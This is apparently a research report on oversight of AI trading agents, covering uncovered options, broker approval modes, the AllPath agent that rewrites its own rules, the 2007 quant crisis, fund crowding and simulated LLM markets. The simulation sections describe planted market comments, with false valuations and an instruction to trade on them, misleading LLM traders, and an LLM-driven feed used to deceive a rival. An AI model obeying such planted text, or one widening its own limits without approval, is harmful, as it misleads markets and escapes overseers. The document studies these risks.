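A call option gives its buyer the right to buy 100 shares at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. The seller receives a payment, the premium, and must deliver the shares if the buyer uses that right. The call is uncovered if the seller has neither the shares nor an offsetting option.

Suppose a stock trades at $100 and an agent sells one uncovered call with a strike of $110, for a premium of $200. If the stock ends below $110, the buyer lets the option lapse and the agent keeps the $200. If the stock ends at $150, the agent must buy 100 shares for $15,000 and deliver them for $11,000, losing $3,800 after the premium. Each further $1 rise in the share price adds $100 to the loss, and the share price has no upper limit.

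The agent could cap the loss by spending $100 of the premium on a second call with a strike of $120, which gains when the stock rises above that price:

| Stock price at the end | Uncovered call | With the second call |
|---|---|---|
| $105 | +$200 | +$100 |
| $120 | −$800 | −$900 |
| $150 | −$3,800 | −$900 |
| $300 | −$18,800 | −$900 |

In most months the stock stays below $110 and the uncovered call earns twice as much. A model or manager evaluating a run of such months could easily treat the second call as a waste of money. People have made this mistake without AI. Wang and Saxena cite a fund that sold uncovered options on natural gas. In 2018, after the gas price jumped 18%, the fund told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and that they might owe more.

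The thresholds in the earlier example of a $1 billion fund also fail for uncovered calls. If the fund buys $25 million of a biotechnology stock, it can lose at most $25 million. If it instead sells uncovered calls on $25 million of the stock, with a strike at the current price, and a successful drug trial triples the share price, it loses $50 million minus the premium. Both trades are below the fund's $30 million threshold on notional value.

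A capped loss can still be large. An agent that sells a put, which obliges it to buy 100 shares at the strike price, can lose almost the whole cost of those shares if the company fails. The audit's term "unbounded" describes how much a position could lose and doesn't account for how likely that loss is.

### What the customer is approving

Two of the three approval-only systems are commercial products from the brokers Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, and the third is a personal project. In both commercial products, the AI drafts an order and the customer decides whether to send it. The AI can draft any order that the account has permission to place, and approval doesn't limit how much that order can lose. For example, if the account may sell uncovered calls, the AI can draft an order to sell one, and the potential loss is unlimited once the customer approves it.

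The customer can reject an order, but approval protects them only if they notice the problem. Suppose the agent means to place the pair of calls above but leaves out the second. The remaining order is simpler, expresses the same view of the stock, and brings in $200 instead of $100. Wang and Saxena point out that such an order looks routine. To reject it, the customer has to notice that the second call is missing.

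A line reading "maximum loss: unlimited" would make human review much easier, and software can calculate the maximum loss from the order and any shares or options that cover it. Of the 22 systems that can place orders, only four compute a maximum loss and enforce a limit on it beforehand. None of the four can reach unbounded loss. Ten of the 22 enforce some limit outside the model, but Wang and Saxena count mandatory approval as a limit, so fewer than ten may have a numerical cap. A cap on the number of contracts wouldn't prevent unbounded loss, because selling a single uncovered call creates that risk.

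Wang and Saxena want brokers to give AI agents a separate permission level that excludes uncovered selling, even when the customer's account allows it. By their count, this would remove unbounded loss from six of the eight broker products. It would also hinder some professionals who sell calls against offsetting positions held at another broker. For them, a better check would compute the worst loss across the whole portfolio, which only the firm itself can see.

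One of the three approval-only products now also offers a mode that doesn't require approval. When Interactive Brokers (2026) launched its AI connection on 1 June, it advertised that "The Client Approves Every Trade." On 21 October it added a second mode, Autonomous Trading, in which the AI submits orders without approval. According to Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, the AI trades in a separate part of the account that holds only cash the customer has moved there, and it can't borrow or sell short. The worst loss should therefore be about the amount of that cash. The original mode has no such cap of its own, so the new mode is arguably safer for someone worried about a ruinous loss, even though nobody approves the trades.

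Customers qualify for the new mode by passing a 12-question test or by making at least ten trades over two weeks in the mode that requires approval. Ten trades show that a customer has used the product, but they are too few to establish how reliable the AI is. Even if all ten were sound, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate would be about 26%.

The audit's counts can't be used to estimate how many professional firms require approval, because it covers public tools. Wang and Saxena could not find proprietary trading desks' systems, which aren't published. The scores describe documented designs, and a live product may have safeguards that its documentation omits. One person did the initial scoring, an LLM helped with the rest, and no second person checked the judgement calls. Wang and Saxena found no public report of a loss from an autonomous options agent.

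Professional firms may still use these products. TradeStation targets hedge funds and proprietary trading firms in marketing its AI connection, and promises that the AI can never exceed the permissions and risk limits already set on an account. A strict loss limit on the account would therefore protect a firm even if its reviewer approved everything.

### AllPath: an agent that rewrites its own rules

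Approval can also apply to the rules that produce orders. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a personal LLM agent that has traded simulated money at live market prices since August 2026. The agent also keeps a second account that never sends orders and copies the real holdings of its operator, the paper's first author.

Each AllPath strategy is a text file with a reason for holding a stock and a list of rules. The example included with the software has rules to buy $8,000 of Nvidia if the account holds none and the price is below $205, sell the whole position if the price falls below $170, and sell 30% of it once its profit passes 40%. Every 15 to 60 minutes during market hours, ordinary code, with no AI model involved, compares the rules with current prices. When a rule applies, the code places the order, asks the operator to approve it, or only sends a notification, depending on a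 setting in the file.

The model does its main work after the market closes, when it reviews the day, looks things up within a fixed number of steps, and may propose changes to the reasons and the rules. It has no tools for placing orders during this review, and it can't change the setting that decides whether a strategy needs approval.

Zhang and Li divide the checking by the kind of error each checker can catch. Code checks numerical limits, such as caps on order value and daily trades. It also checks that a proposed rule change starts from the current version of the file and alters only the parts the model may edit. The model reviews its own trades and rules. The operator handles questions of judgement, such as whether a rule sells too early.

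### Two vetoes

From 11 to 27 August, the operator had to approve every rule change from the nightly review. The model proposed six, and he approved four.

The first proposal fixed a fault in the Nvidia strategy's purchase limits. The strategy was meant to limit further purchases once the stock reached a certain share of the account, but the file gave the limits as percentages and the code read them as fractions. The code therefore treated a limit of 12% as 1,200%, which could never stop a purchase. The model found the mismatch while reviewing the strategy and proposed working limits of 16% and 20%.

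The operator vetoed two proposals, one for the chipmaker TSMC on 21 August and one for Nvidia on 27 August. Both strategies had rules to buy more shares if the price dipped, but prices had risen too far above those levels. The model proposed adding a purchase close to the current price and, for Nvidia, also raising the limits on the stock's share of the account. The stated reason was that this would be buying at a level where the price had found support, not chasing a rise.

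Both proposals passed every automatic check, but the operator refused them. He believed that chip stocks move in cycles, that the rally was temporary, and that the price would eventually return to the levels in the original rules. The automatic checks could not settle this disagreement because they only tested whether the new rules were valid and stayed within the permitted parts of the file.

It is unclear whether the vetoes helped. Zhang and Li don't report the account's returns, and argue that the period was too short to support a conclusion about performance. The operator's reason was a forecast, which may have been wrong, and he recorded it on 12 September, more than two weeks after the second veto. The cases show that a person can contribute a view of the market that isn't in the model or the code. But two vetoes in six proposals are too few to show how often this happens, since the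 true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%.

### Five weeks without approval

From the evening of 27 August, rule changes from the nightly review took effect within about two minutes if they passed the code's checks. By 2 October the model had made 56 changes this way, and the code had rejected none. The system would require approval again if the account lost more than a set fraction of its value, but this never happened.

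The operator still reviewed the agent's work, but later. The model added 19 rules during this period, and he removed 11 of them, typically after eight days. That count may overstate the number of bad rules, because four of the 11 were the same rule, which the model had added to four strategies on one day and the operator removed on another. He may also have removed some rules while reorganising a strategy for other reasons. But any rule he did consider a mistake could affect trades until he removed it.

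Changes that the operator discussed with the agent in a chat still needed his approval. He approved 53 of these 57 proposals and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced the other three. His part in the conversations probably explains much of the high approval rate, so the rate doesn't reliably indicate whether he would have approved the 56 automatic changes.

An approval step wouldn't have caught some of the worst faults, because they didn't involve a proposal. For several days, all four of the agent's live strategies had the status "draft", so the code never checked their rules and their stop-losses (rules that sell after a fall) were inactive. Every screen displayed the strategies as normal. During the autonomous period, the system also recorded five trades that never happened, because the broker's reply had the right format but contained no order number. The operator found both faults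 by looking through the system himself.

AllPath is one agent with one operator, who also helped write the paper. Its two periods came one after the other in different markets. No money was at risk, which could make a reviewer more relaxed or less likely to interfere out of fear. The individual cases are useful, but they can't establish which arrangement is safer.

### Approving a rule instead of a trade

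AllPath's operator approved both individual orders and rules. Approving an order authorized one purchase or sale, while approving a rule authorized every later trade made under it, including trades at prices nobody had yet seen. The 16% and 20% limits on Nvidia, for example, would govern purchases for as long as they stayed in the file.

At a larger fund, one change to a sizing rule can alter every position without triggering any threshold on individual trades. Suppose a hypothetical fund holds 40 positions of $20 million each, spread evenly over eight sectors, and sizes them by dividing a $5 million risk budget by each stock's volatility. If a person or program raises the budget to $5.5 million, every target rises by 10% and the fund buys another $2 million of each stock. That is below its $5 million threshold for a single change, and the $10 million added in each sector is below its $20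 million limit on unreviewed purchases. The fund has then bought $80 million of stock, 8% of its NAV, without human review. A reviewer could have covered all 40 purchases with one decision on the budget change.

Rule changes can also wait longer than orders. AllPath's operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on the first six rule changes, and as long as 80.7 hours over a weekend, which is tolerable for a strategy meant to last months. Much shorter delays are a problem for orders. The agent noted that approval took between 20 minutes and two hours, during which prices moved. A rule to sell shares in the chipmaker Micron above $1,050 ended in a sale at $1,038, and one to buy below $1,030 ended in a purchase at $1,034.

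But a rule is harder to judge than a trade, because its effects depend on what the market does next. AllPath's screen for approving an order shows the current price, how far it has moved since the rule applied, and roughly how many shares the order would buy. For a rule change, the screen shows the old and new text with the model's reasons, but no estimate of how positions would change. A firm could add this estimate by running both versions of the rule on its current holdings and on a few past crashes, then showing the reviewer the resulting position sizes. In the example above, the reviewer would see a $2 million increase in each stock and, more importantly, the $80 million total.

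The firm would still need limits on individual trades. A harmless rule can produce a dangerous position when a data feed fails, and a reviewer who approved the rule months earlier won't be there to stop it. The agent should not be able to rewrite those limits. The Nvidia limits that AllPath's model proposed raising were written into the strategy's rules, so after 27 August it could have raised them without approval. The caps on the value of each order and the number of trades per day were in separate code that the model couldn't change.

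Approving a system's rules also requires that they be written down. AllPath's model writes the rules and ordinary code carries them out, so the operator can read exactly what will trigger a purchase. An LLM agent that picks each position size afresh has no written rules to approve. The nearest equivalents are its prompt, its stored notes and the version of the model it runs on, and a change to any of these can alter the size of every later trade.

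Even AllPath has this gap, because its agent could write general lessons without approval and use them in later reviews. By the end of the study, the simulated account had 141 such lessons. While the operator was approving rule changes, a mistaken lesson could at worst lead to a mistaken proposal, which he would see before it took effect. Once approval ended, the agent could write a mistaken lesson, turn it into a rule and trade on it before he saw either.

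## August 2007: similar funds cut positions together

Over a few days in August 2007, many quantitative funds with similar holdings cut their positions at the same time. Knight Capital lost money because its limits didn't work, but these funds' limits probably did, and the selling they required made everyone's losses worse. Each fund had a sensible reason to cut its positions, so a reviewer who looked at only one fund's trades would have had little cause to object.

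*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) is the best-known early account. Khandani and Lo worked at MIT, and Lo was also chief scientific officer of an investment firm, but they had no access to the affected funds' trading records.

### Three days of losses and a rebound

Most of the hardest-hit funds were market-neutral. They held long and short positions of equal value, so a rise or fall in the whole stock market should have had little effect on them. In the week of 6 August, some of the most consistent funds in the industry suffered their worst losses ever. Press reports the following week put losses for the month so far at 5% to 30%. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

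Since the funds kept their trades secret, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it buys the stocks that did worst the day before and shorts the ones that did best:

weight of a stock = −(1/N) × (its return yesterday − the average return yesterday)

N is the number of stocks, about 3,700 US shares in 2007. A stock that fell 3% more than the average gets a long position three times as large as one that fell 1% more. The strategy makes money when prices bounce back and loses when they keep moving in the same direction. A large fund selling out of its holdings keeps prices moving in the same direction, so a sudden loss in the simulation can indicate a big liquidation that outsiders cannot see.

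| Day in August 2007 | S&P 500 | Simulated strategy | With 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

From Tuesday to Thursday the strategy lost 6.85% before the extra leverage. Its daily returns in 2006 had a standard deviation of 0.52%, so the loss was 7.6 standard deviations for a three-day period. The S&P 500 rose on the first two of those days. When a market-neutral fund closes its positions, it sells some stocks and buys back others, so individual prices can change a lot while the index barely moves.

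The 8:1 column assumes $4 of long positions and $4 of short positions for each dollar of the fund's capital, four times as much as in the column before it. Khandani and Lo had no data on how much funds actually borrowed, so they inferred the ratio from the strategy's shrinking profits. Its average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006 as more money went into the same trades, and a fund would have needed leverage of nearly 8:1 to keep earning the 1998 return.

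By Thursday evening, the leveraged strategy had lost about a quarter of its capital. It finished the week down 5.5% with compounding if it kept its positions through Friday's rebound, and down about 15% if it halved them at Thursday's closing prices. Nobody knew on Thursday that prices would recover, so the cut was reasonable on the information available. If Friday had repeated Thursday's loss, the strategy would have been down 32% with its full positions and 28% after halving them.

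### Who sold first

Khandani and Lo infer that one or more large market-neutral portfolios were liquidated on 7 and 8 August. They suspect the seller was a bank's trading desk or a multi-strategy hedge fund that had lost money on mortgages and sold shares because they were easy to sell. Their evidence is indirect. The losses came just after firms would have added up their results for July, a terrible month for credit. The losses were worst in shares of medium-sized companies, where this kind of strategy is most practical. Prices also largely recovered on Friday 10 August, which would be odd if investors had sold because of bad news about the companies.

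In the second part of Khandani and Lo's account, the first losses led other funds to deleverage, or cut positions to reduce leverage or risk. Some presumably chose to do so, while others had breached limits set by their lenders or prime brokers, the banks that finance hedge funds and handle their trades. They call these cuts "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous", because so many funds made them at once.

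Khandani and Lo simulated the returns from real share prices, but they inferred who sold first, why, and in what order other funds followed. They also give an alternative version in which no one was forced to sell at first. Several managers may have separately decided in early August that it would be prudent to reduce leverage, without realising how many others held the same stocks. Outsiders can't tell which version is right. The second is more troubling for a firm that reviews only large changes, because several moderate decisions in the same week would be enough to start the selling, even if no fund was failing.

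Khandani and Lo (2011) revised their earlier account using transaction records. They attributed the losses to deleveraging throughout July and the first week of August, and to a temporary withdrawal of market makers, the firms that take the other side of trades, starting on 8 August. Their simulations pointed to selling before Tuesday 7 August, including a 45-minute burst on 1 August and a longer one on Monday 6 August, from the open until 1 p.m. Their abstract also reports signs that funds kept closing such positions until the end of the year.

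Both papers depend on the funds having owned similar stocks. Khandani and Lo think this was likely, because researchers who study the same historical prices tend to find the same patterns, such as cheap stocks beating expensive ones. Many funds also used the same few commercial risk models to build their portfolios. Sharing a strategy is equally dangerous whether the idea behind it is good or bad. In a thought experiment, Khandani and Lo imagine many funds following a rule that has nothing to do with the companies. They buy every stock with an odd identification number and short every stock with an even one. If one large fund closes its positions quickly, all the others lose money.

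Crowding had probably grown a lot over the previous decade. In August 1998, when Russia's default caused huge losses at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, the simulated strategy showed no clear effect. By 2007 more money was invested in such strategies, leverage was probably higher, and more firms ran both credit and equity portfolios, so losses on mortgages could lead them to sell unrelated shares.

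### How one fund's caution becomes another fund's loss

The selling in August 2007 fits a loop that a sizing rule can create without any mistake in the code:

price fall → higher measured volatility, or losses → smaller target positions → selling → further price fall

The same thing happens in reverse for short positions, where funds buy to close and push prices up.

The invented $1 billion fund from earlier, using volatility scaling with a $5 million risk budget, holds $20 million of a stock with a volatility of 25%. If the price drops 5% and the volatility estimate rises to 30%, the holding shrinks to $19 million and the target falls to $16.7 million, so the fund sells $2.3 million. Nobody reviews the sale because it is well under the fund's $5 million threshold for a single change.

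Assume that this sale pushes the price down by another 0.05%, a hundredth of the original fall. The fund can ignore an effect that small. If fifty funds hold the same position and use the same rule, they sell about $117 million between them and push the price down by another 2.5%. That fall leads to more selling. If every round of selling causes a fall k times as large as the one before, the total is

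total fall = first fall / (1 − k)

For the fund alone, k is 0.01 and the 5% fall becomes 5.05%. With fifty funds, k is 0.5 and the fall becomes 10%. With a hundred, k reaches 1 and the formula no longer gives an answer. The selling continues until other investors buy or the funds have nothing left to sell. In reality k would change from round to round, but the example shows why a test of one fund's rule can give a reassuring result. The fund can measure its own effect on prices, but it usually doesn't know how many others will sell with it.

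Losses can drive the loop even if the volatility estimate never changes. A fund with $100 million of capital and $400 million of stock has a leverage of 4. If the stock falls 5%, the fund loses $20 million. It then has $380 million of stock and $80 million of capital, so its leverage rises to 4.75. To get back to 4, it must sell $60 million of stock, three times what it lost. A hard limit on leverage would force this sale whatever the fund's managers thought of the price.

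The same feedback also increases positions in calm markets. Strategies that buy after falls and sell after rises tend to smooth price movements. Khandani and Lo point out that this lowers measured volatility, which funds then use to justify more leverage. Volatility scaling raises leverage automatically as measured volatility falls, so positions are largest just before the calm ends. Past data also contain no warning if the crowded trade has never unwound before. This is one reason to doubt that anyone saw a 25-standard-deviation event, and it is much more likely that the estimate of the standard deviation was too low.

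A fund that keeps its positions while the others cut theirs bears the largest losses and may run out of credit before prices recover. Using less leverage to begin with would help, but Khandani and Lo note that a fund that does this while its rivals don't will report lower returns in good years and may lose its investors.

### Fifty trades too small to review

Small trades can add up to a large flow even without a price shock. Suppose fifty firms each trade $4 million of the same stock on the same day, below any of their review thresholds, and each is as likely to buy as to sell. The net flow is their total purchases minus their total sales. Its standard deviation in millions of dollars is

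4 × √(N + N(N−1)ρ)

where N is the number of firms and ρ is the correlation between the directions of any two firms' trades. The first N inside the square root comes from each firm's own trade. N(N−1) counts the ways that one firm's trade can line up with another's, and with fifty firms there are 2,450 of them, so even a low correlation has a large effect.

| Correlation (ρ) | How often two firms trade in the same direction | Standard deviation of the net flow |
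|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $28 million |
| 0.1 | 55% | $69 million |
| 0.5 | 75% | $143 million |
| 1 | 100% | $200 million |

When the firms decide independently, most of their purchases and sales cancel out. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.5, the typical imbalance is five times as large. If all fifty firms sell, the market has to absorb $200 million in sales, but each firm records only one ordinary $4 million trade.

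Adding firms makes a market safer only if they decide independently. When the correlation between firms is zero, going from fifty firms to a hundred raises the standard deviation of the imbalance from $28 million to $40 million, so the imbalance shrinks as a share of total trading. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation rises from $143 million to $284 million, so that share barely changes.

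No firm can fix this with its own threshold. If one firm lowered its threshold to $1 million, its reviewer would see its own $4 million sale but not those of the other 49 firms. The correlation between firms' trades also changes with the news. Fifty firms may trade almost independently for years and then all sell on the day that volatility doubles, so the average correlation in calm markets is a poor predictor of the correlation on the worst day.

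### Hedge funds and UK government bonds in 2026

A recent case ended better. Hedge funds often buy UK government bonds, called gilts, with money borrowed through repo. They sell a bond for cash and agree to buy it back later at a slightly higher price, so the bond serves as security for a loan. This lets a fund hold far more bonds than it could buy with its own capital.

When war broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States in early 2026, energy prices jumped and government bonds fell around the world. Some hedge funds closed positions that many funds held, mostly in short-dated gilts. By late March, hedge funds had cut their total net gilt repo borrowing by 21%, or £19 billion, to £74 billion, according to the Bank of England.

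The bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that this deleveraging had amplified the rise in yields, which rise when bond prices fall. Two-year government bond yields rose by 1 percentage point in the UK, compared with 0.72 points in Germany and 0.61 in the US. The committee did not estimate how much of the UK rise came from the hedge funds, and the UK's exposure to gas prices could explain some of the gap.

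Markets absorbed the sales, which the committee attributed partly to repo markets that kept working. Funds could still borrow, so they had more time to sell than a fund whose lender had withdrawn credit. The risk remains because a small number of funds still pursue similar strategies in several countries' bonds. The committee did not link the episode to AI. As in 2007, holding the same positions with borrowed money was enough to make funds sell together.

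### Whether AI makes funds more alike

AI could raise or lower the correlation. Sury expects dozens of funds to build on the same two or three large language models, feed them the same company reports, and end up with the same positions. He compares the danger to the summer of 2025, when long-short equity funds lost an estimated 4% in under two months while the wider market rose 8%. That episode may be an example of crowding, but he offers no evidence that language models caused it.

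Funds that use different models may still make the same trades. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of two funds, one using a transformer and the other a combination of several models. If both learn from similar prices and filings and aim for similar results, they can still choose the same trade. The paper proposes adding a penalty for overlap before a model's portfolio is final, so that a position has to be more attractive if many others probably hold it. A fund would still need a way to estimate what the others hold.

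*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) reports that the Sharpe ratio of a strategy that trades on news, the return earned per unit of volatility, fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after language models that can process news became widely available in 2018. The paper takes this as a sign of crowding, but falling profits are weak evidence of shared positions because prices may have started to reflect news faster. A firm could check that such a strategy was working as designed and still not learn how many others were running it.

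Flexible models trained on different data and for different horizons could, however, find different trades, which firms cannot do if they all apply the textbook formula to the same prices. People also copy each other without AI. *Birds of a Feather*, a study of UK hedge funds, found that managers who had once worked for the same employer invested more similarly, especially if they had worked there at the same time. A fair test of whether AI makes funds trade more alike therefore has to compare AI funds with funds run by people who share training, friends and rumours.

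Funds with unrelated forecasts may own different stocks, yet the sizing step may lead all of them to cut their positions when the same measure of market volatility jumps. The LLM agents in DXRG's second fleet, whose leverage did not depend on volatility, would not have joined this volatility-driven selling, but they would have carried much more risk in volatile markets.

### What funds' holdings and returns show

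The most direct evidence comes from *Implications of AI Usage for Financial Stability* (2025), by Leung, Wong and Lu, researchers at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority. They used ChatGPT to find equity funds whose prospectuses described using AI in investment decisions, and matched 2,698 of them with 2,374 similar funds whose prospectuses did not. They followed each fund's monthly holdings from January 2022 to June 2024.

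When other AI funds increased their total holding of an asset by 1%, an AI fund increased its own by about 0.18% on average. The figure for non-AI funds was 0.14%, so AI funds traded only slightly more alike. The similarity depended on what they used AI for. The figure was 0.20% among funds that used it to predict asset values, but slightly negative between those funds and AI funds that did not.

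The funds also differed in months of high expected volatility. Those that used AI to predict values slightly increased their holdings of risky assets, perhaps because prices looked cheap. Those that used it to read market sentiment cut their holdings by about 11%, compared with 2% for funds without AI. So the sentiment funds could add to a sell-off, while the value funds could soften it. The prospectuses may be inaccurate, and people at these funds may have made many of the final decisions. None of the figures shows how similar the funds would be if AI alone set the position sizes.

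*AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compared US funds whose advisers disclose using AI with US funds whose advisers apparently don't, and found no clear difference between the groups. The AI group's returns moved together slightly less. Its funds overlapped more in what they sold during three periods of stress, by 1.6 percentage points in March 2020, 4.1 in August 2024 and 3.3 in April 2025. All four differences could be due to chance. The study could reliably have detected only an overlap difference of about 6 points or more, so it doesn't rule out a smaller effect that might still matter in a crash.

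Meng and Chen also show that a study can easily find convergence that has little to do with AI. Among 1,556 large investment managers, portfolio similarity rose by 67% between 2013 and 2025, but by only 13% without the ten largest stocks. Much of the apparent herding came from the growth of a few giant companies that nearly everyone owns.

The evidence on AI-driven hedge funds covers returns rather than holdings. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) found that these funds' returns move together less than those of their peers. The average correlation between two AI funds was 0.021, against 0.124 for other funds with the same type of strategy, according to a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). However, an August 2025 draft of the paper reported that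 AI funds moved together more than their peers, so the result deserves some caution. AI-driven funds also managed only about $12 billion in 2024, so even if they had all sold at once, the effect on large markets would probably have been modest.

*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) reports much more alarming figures, but for artificial portfolios generated to match general features of real filings. These portfolios became 58% more similar among institutions that adopted AI and 19% more similar among the rest. The result shows what could happen under the paper's assumptions and doesn't measure what funds own.

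The evidence for crowding is stronger than the evidence for AI's part in it. *Study finds 'significant' crowding in hedge funds*, a Risk.net report, describes work by Brown, Howard and Lundblad that used funds' regulatory filings to link crowded long positions to larger losses in stressed markets. Acadian's *Misplaced Anxiety?* disputes that quantitative funds are dangerously crowded today, on the grounds that valuation spreads, short selling and differences in performance all look fairly ordinary. Acadian is a quantitative manager with an interest in reassuring clients, but those indicators are reasonable ones to check.

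All the fund comparisons use monthly or quarterly data, but the August 2007 crisis began and largely reversed within a week. According to Khandani and Lo, an index of market-neutral equity hedge funds lost only 0.39% over the whole month, so a researcher with only monthly returns could have missed the crisis. To find out whether AI sizing makes funds sell together, a researcher would need daily positions, the model and data behind each position, and a record of when people overrode the model, none of which public filings contain.

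## Simulated markets of LLM traders

In a simulated market, researchers can record the model and data behind every trade, then replay the same market with more AI traders. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* and found that LLM traders can make prices much more accurate or much less accurate, depending on whether the information they share is true.

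### Agents that follow instructions at a loss

In an earlier simulation, *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) tested whether LLM agents stick to a trading strategy at all. The market had a single stock, which paid an average dividend of $1.40 a round. Cash earned 5%, so a share was worth 1.40 / 0.05 = $28. In the basic version, eight agents each started with $1 million and 10,000 shares. All of them ran on GPT-4o, and each had a short written role, such as value investor, trend follower or market maker. Each round, an agent saw recent prices, the outstanding orders and its own holdings, then chose how many shares to buy or sell and at what price. It could not borrow or sell short.

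In one round, an agent with the role of speculator calculated the $28 value, read the last price of $29, and offered to sell 1,000 shares at $29.50. That was a tenth of its holding, an amount its role did not specify.

Lopez-Lira tested how closely agents followed their roles by varying the price from 0.1 to 3.5 times the stock's value while keeping everything else fixed. Value investors tended to buy below the value and sell above it, while trend followers gave less weight to the value and more to recent prices. Orders were typically larger when the price was far from the agent's own valuation. Agents kept to their roles even when this lost them money. Lopez-Lira describes this as a consistent pattern but does not report how often it held.

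DXRG's agents also followed users' leverage instructions when these gave a specific figure. A prompt can therefore act as a sizing rule, and an agent may keep applying a bad rule after a human trader would have abandoned it. Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on the same model could react alike and destabilise a market. But he used only one model, so his results can't show how much of any similarity in behaviour comes from the model rather than the prompts.

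The agents corrected underpricing better than overpricing. The price climbed towards $28 when the stock started at $14, half its value, but was still far too high after 15 rounds when it started at $56, twice its value. This difference may have more to do with the experiment's setup than with language models, because two of the eight agents had instructions to be optimistic, none had instructions to be pessimistic, and none could sell short.

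### More accurate prices when the information is right

Ross and colleagues gave their market three kinds of participant: LLM agents, noise traders that buy and sell at random, and a market maker that always quotes prices with a 0.5% spread. The market has one asset and runs for 100 rounds. The asset's true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 in round 33 and drops to $90 in round 66. Each LLM agent sees the current price, recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and an imperfect estimate of the true value. It decides whether to trade and how many shares. The price then moves by a simple rule:

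new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / number of traders

The constant δ is larger in a thin market, where trades move the price more. If ten traders together buy 50 more shares than they sell, and δ is 0.2, the price rises by $1.

The researchers raised the share of LLM agents from none to all, in separate runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. With each model, the average gap between price and value shrank steadily as LLM agents replaced noise traders. These are the results when LLM agents made up the whole market:

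| Model | Extra shares ordered per $1 of mispricing | Average remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

The models that traded in larger sizes did better, and they scored lower on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the result is a problem for a firm that reviews trades by size. When the value jumps by $20, the Gemini agent orders about 30 shares and the Sonnet agent about 23. A review threshold of 25 shares would delay the Gemini agent's order when the price is most wrong, even though that order would do the most to correct it.

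The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because it is measured against traders that act at random. A one-line program that bought below the estimated value and sold above it would also have improved prices, but the study didn't include one. Adding more LLM agents also made the market more unstable at its worst moments, even as average accuracy improved.

### One false story for every trader

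The researchers then added eight market comments to what every agent read each round. In the neutral version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions. In the hostile version, all eight contained a claim that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower figure.

The LLM agents kept prices closer to the true value than noise traders did when the commentary was neutral. With hostile commentary, the pricing error grew as the share of LLM agents rose, and in a market made up entirely of LLM agents it was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone.

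The jump from $100 to $120 shows how this happens. An agent that relies on the estimate treats the stock as $20 underpriced and buys. An agent that follows the commentary lowers the estimate to between $92 and $96, treats a price near $100 as too high, and sells. With neutral commentary, every order from all three models pushed the price towards the true value. With hostile commentary, the proportion of such orders fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, the most capable of the three, which did worse than chance.

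A false story therefore made the agents' agreement harmful instead of helpful. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of sharing a story from the effect of believing one, because all the agents read the same comments in both versions. A cleaner test would tell half the agents that the estimate was too high and the other half that it was too low. If their errors then cancelled out, that would show that agreement caused the damage. The hostile comments also contained an instruction, so the agents may have failed partly because of the obedience that Lopez-Lira observed.

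Someone could profit from planting such a story. In a simulation by Ren and colleagues, a reinforcement-learning trader controlled an LLM that posted on a social feed. The trader learned to mislead another trader that followed the feed's sentiment, and raised its own profit by about 50%.

A review threshold would offer weak protection. An agent that sells 20 shares it thinks are overpriced has made an ordinary trade for a plausible reason, and a reviewer who has read the same commentary as the agent may agree. The reviewer needs a valuation from a source the agent didn't use.

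### Whether stronger models agree more

The title's claim about better models comes from a separate experiment with no market in it. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions. They split each model's trade into two parts:

trade = λ × (value − price) + remainder

The number λ measures how strongly the model responds to a wrong price. The remainder is everything else that affects the trade. Like the trades of the fifty firms in the earlier example, the remainders of different models mostly cancel out across a market unless they are correlated.

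Among the 21 possible pairs of models, those with higher average scores on either of two general benchmarks tended to have more strongly correlated remainders. Whether the two models came from the same company made no clear difference. Averaging over more and more models could reduce the variance of the remainder only from 0.021 to 0.010, whereas with independent models it would approach zero. A market in which each firm bought from a different AI company might therefore be less diverse than it looked.

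This result is provisional, partly because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could affect much of the result. The researchers also averaged five answers per scenario, which removes some of the randomness in single decisions and makes models look more alike than they would in one live trade.

A correlated remainder isn't necessarily a mistake either. If two models both buy less of a volatile asset, their remainders will be correlated, though each is doing what a careful risk manager would recommend. The figures therefore don't show whether the models share an error or sound judgment. The correlation can still be harmful even when the judgment is sound, as in August 2007, when the problem was many funds making sensible cuts to their positions.

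Finally, the researchers did not combine the two experiments. Each market run contained only one kind of LLM, so they did not test whether a mix of strong models is more dangerous than a mix of weak ones.

### Markets with several different models

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, did mix models, in a simpler market where six agents forecast a price for 50 periods. The average forecast determines the price:

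price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

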